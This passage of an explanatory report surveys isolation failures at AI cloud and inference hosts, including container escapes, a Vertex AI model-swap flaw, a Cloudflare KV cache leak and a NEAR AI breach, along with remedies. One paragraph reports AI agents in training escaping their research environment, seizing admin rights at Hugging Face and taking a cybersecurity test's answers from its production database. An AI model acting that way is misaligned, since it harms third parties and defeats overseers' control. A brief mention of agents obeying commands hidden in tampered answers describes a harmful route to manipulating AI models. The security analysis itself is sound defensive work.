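Slides from another talk by Ben-Sasson and Riancho support the assignments for Replicate and DigitalOcean. At Replicate, they escaped to the node and found a password for the central Redis queue, the same kind of system that Wiz had reached in 2024. Replicate's earlier fixes had blocked access through the neighbouring container's connection, but the password was still on a machine that ran customers' code.

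At Paperspace, DigitalOcean's AI service, the node held powerful Kubernetes credentials. Ben-Sasson and Riancho used them to list 727 nodes and retrieve a stored registry secret. They say the credentials gave access to customers' secrets, source code and models, among other things. The secret on their slide appears to belong to Riancho's own test container, so, as at SAP, the published example proves that the credentials allowed reading secrets but doesn't show that anyone read another customer's.

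The same flaw had very different consequences depending on what the attacker found after leaving the container. SecTor's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2025), the abstract for a later version of the talk, attributes the difference to "varying service architectures and security best practices" but does not describe Azure's architecture. The most likely explanation is that Azure put another barrier behind the container and kept widely valid credentials away from it.

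The three services did different jobs, so this was not a strictly controlled experiment. According to the outside summary, the speakers chose them from more than ten providers they had compromised with the flaw. They seem to have picked these three for contrast, so the results don't imply that a third of AI hosts would do as well as Azure.

Azure Container Instances, the service from the earlier comparison, also had a flaw in its isolation, a different one that Wiz researchers presented in 2026. A summary of the talk by Hillai and Nir (2026), *Push-Pull-Pwn*, describes how they bypassed a proxy and gained cross-tenant access to a cluster. The talk was about container registries, which can connect environments that a provider otherwise keeps apart.

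### The record in 2026

The broadest test so far came from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs). Between April and July 2026, its researchers tested 32 clusters from 25 providers. They compared installed software with lists of known flaws, checked configurations, and built working demonstrations of some attacks (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026, *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*). They did not look for new flaws, and some of the flaws they used had been public for more than three years.

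They still gained access to other tenants' information. One provider gave them a monitoring dashboard that also showed another tenant's machine. The dashboard hid other tenants' data only on screen, and the key it used gave access to every tenant's logs and measurements, including those of banks, telecoms companies and a national intelligence agency. On another provider's network, they could see 532 names of machines and connections, some belonging to other customers.

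In the worst case, which resembled SAP's, a provider had put several tenants on one Kubernetes cluster running software more than two years out of date. Its network rules did not properly block traffic between tenants, and anyone on the internet could reach the program that manages each node. The researchers found three possible ways to run code in another tenant's space and got one working in an afternoon, testing it on a second tenant of their own. The provider took a few months to fix the problem.

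One of the other tenants on that cluster was a prominent seller of inference, so people who sent prompts to that company depended on the isolation of a cloud provider they may never have heard of. An attacker could also have altered the answers. Nanos and colleagues point out that a coding agent set to act without approval might carry out a command hidden in an altered answer.

These findings show that serious isolation faults still existed in 2026, but they are not enough to calculate a precise failure rate. Nanos and colleagues leave most of the providers unnamed and describe the worst faults as individual cases. The providers supplied the clusters for testing, and one said a security key was missing because it had rushed to hand over the machines. The title's "most" is therefore hard to check. SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest, since it sells research and promotes its own rating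 system.

Some providers also left known flaws unpatched. In July 2025, Wiz disclosed CVE-2025-23266, another container escape through NVIDIA's toolkit, together with NVIDIA's fix. A year later, the SemiAnalysis team used it to break out of containers at multiple providers. Only a handful of the neoclouds tested had an automated system for tracking security bulletins, and most of the others patched monthly or less often.

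Large providers had faults as well. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found one in the software that customers use to upload models to Google's Vertex AI. The software placed each model in a temporary storage area whose name an outsider could predict. *Pickle in the Middle* explains that the software checked whether that area existed but not who owned it. An attacker who created the area first would receive the victim's model and have about 2.5 seconds to replace it with a malicious one.

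The attack worked only if the victim had never used the default storage area in that region and had not chosen another. But the attacker needed neither access to the victim's account nor a container escape. When the victim deployed the swapped model, the attacker's code ran in the victim's serving environment. Unit 42 reported the flaw on March 5, 2026. Google made the names unpredictable on March 31 and added the ownership check on April 15.

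Workers AI, Cloudflare's model hosting service, leaked customer data without an attacker. Its customers send requests to shared copies of a model, and from August 27 to September 9, 2026, answers from GLM-5.3 could include text from other customers' requests. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* that 155 responses were affected, all to prompts longer than 681,280 tokens, the small pieces of text that models process.

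One group of GPUs processed each prompt and stored the intermediate results in a memory called the KV cache, and another group used those results to generate the answer. Cloudflare allowed prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the first group had room for only 681,280. Cloudflare knew about the gap and assumed that SGLang, the open-source program running the model, would reject prompts that didn't fit. SGLang did reject them, but it replaced each with a one-token placeholder and let the request continue. The second group then read all the memory reserved for the original prompt, most of which still held data from earlier requests.

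The customer saw a fluent answer and no error message. Cloudflare's tests before launch had checked speed and status codes but not what the answers contained. Another SGLang user had reported the bug in July, as a cause of nonsense output rather than a leak. According to Baba Aissa (2026), in *Chez Cloudflare, un modèle d'IA a renvoyé à certains clients le contenu*, a security researcher alerted Cloudflare on September 8. Cloudflare fixed the problem the next day and published its account, *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026), on October 26. Cornelißen reports that Cloudflare found no sign of deliberate exploitation.

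In November a real intruder used a different flaw in SGLang to attack NEAR AI, a company that sells private inference. The intruder ran code on one inference server and moved from there into other systems. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) confirms that the intruder downloaded account details of about 100 users and obtained data from 18 AI agents, including chat histories. NEAR AI did not say whether the intruder was a customer, so this may not have been one tenant attacking another. Either way, several customers shared the server, and the intruder could have watched all their requests as they were processed.

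Hugging Face suffered another breach in July 2026, this time by AI agents that OpenAI was training. Nanos and colleagues report that the agents got out of OpenAI's research environment and attacked the service that processes datasets on Hugging Face. They uploaded files that made its machines reveal credentials and then run the agents' code. By July 11 they had administrator rights on several Kubernetes clusters. OpenAI wrote that the agents were looking for solutions to a cybersecurity test and took them from Hugging Face's production database.

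The attack on Hugging Face used a different entry point from those Wiz used in 2024, but uploaded material again led to broad privileges inside the provider. According to Nanos and colleagues, the cluster had no rule to reject pods with dangerous settings. Even SAP's incomplete controls in early 2024 blocked some of those settings. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on July 13, which suggests that its monitoring worked better than its internal barriers.

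### What the remedies would have stopped

Wiz advises providers to assume that a container will fail and to put at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine, between tenants. The SemiAnalysis tests support this advice. At several providers, the researchers escaped from a container but were still inside a virtual machine, which limited what they could reach. They did not try to break out of the virtual machine, so the tests don't show how strong that barrier was.

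A virtual machine around each pod would not have stopped the original Replicate attack, because the helper shared a pod with the customer's code and would have been inside the same virtual machine. The later escape to Replicate's node might still have exposed the queue's password if the helper kept it there. Virtual machines alone would not have protected SAP's unauthenticated services either, once customers could reach them over the network. They would have helped most at Paperspace, as long as DigitalOcean kept the cluster's credentials outside them.

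gVisor, Google's substitute kernel for containers, is a lighter alternative. Ben-Sasson and Riancho recommend it, but Wiz also confirmed that CVE-2024-0132 affected gVisor when it ran with NVIDIA's toolkit. The last step of the attack needed adjustment on some systems. gVisor may block many attacks on the ordinary kernel, but it offers less protection when a privileged program outside it makes the mistake.

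These barriers are harder to build around GPUs than around ordinary processors. The hosting company Fly.io ran GPUs behind small virtual machines and wrote in *We Were Wrong About GPUs* that NVIDIA's software was not designed for that setup. Its security team was especially worried because GPUs transfer data directly to and from memory. sysdesign-wiki's summary of that post, also titled *We Were Wrong About GPUs* (2025), reports that Fly.io used a dedicated pool of hardware, had two outside security assessments, and spent months trying and failing to share GPUs between virtual machines. A customer's post, *GPU migration*, reports that Fly.io would end its GPU service on July 31, 2026.

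Fly.io's experience does not prove that secure sharing is unaffordable, because the company also thought it had built the wrong product for the market. *FLYT Transparent and Elastic GPU Provisioning for Multi Tenant Cloud Services* reports sharing GPUs among virtual machines at speeds within 12–15% of normal for most workloads. This figure excludes the engineering and security work that Fly.io found so expensive.

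Giving each tenant separate nodes would not have been enough at Hugging Face in 2024, or later at Replicate and Paperspace, because the nodes held credentials that worked far beyond those nodes. Separate nodes also leave GPUs idle, which sharing was supposed to avoid, so they suit customers with steady workloads or very sensitive data better than someone who runs a model a few times a day.

Requiring logins on internal services would have stopped more of the 2024 attacks, including those on SAP's shared drives and Tiller. But a login protects other tenants only if its permissions are narrow. Replicate's queue had a password and the neocloud's dashboard had a key, and each gave access to far more than one customer's data. Narrowing permissions requires no extra GPUs, but the provider has to issue, replace and check many more logins.

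None of these measures would have fixed SGLang or the storage check in Vertex AI, which needed to require proof of ownership. NEAR AI used confidential computing, in which the hardware shields a program's memory from the machine's operator, but the company acknowledged that this does not protect against a flaw in the program itself. Separate inference servers for each customer would have prevented Cloudflare's mix-up, but Cloudflare would have had to give up the shared model that the service sells.

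A less demanding way to protect services like Workers AI is to check the memory itself. SGLang can now compare checksums, short numbers calculated from the data, to confirm that the memory one group of GPUs reads matches what the other group sent. Cornelißen notes that the option does not yet cover every type of model and is off by default because of the extra work it adds.
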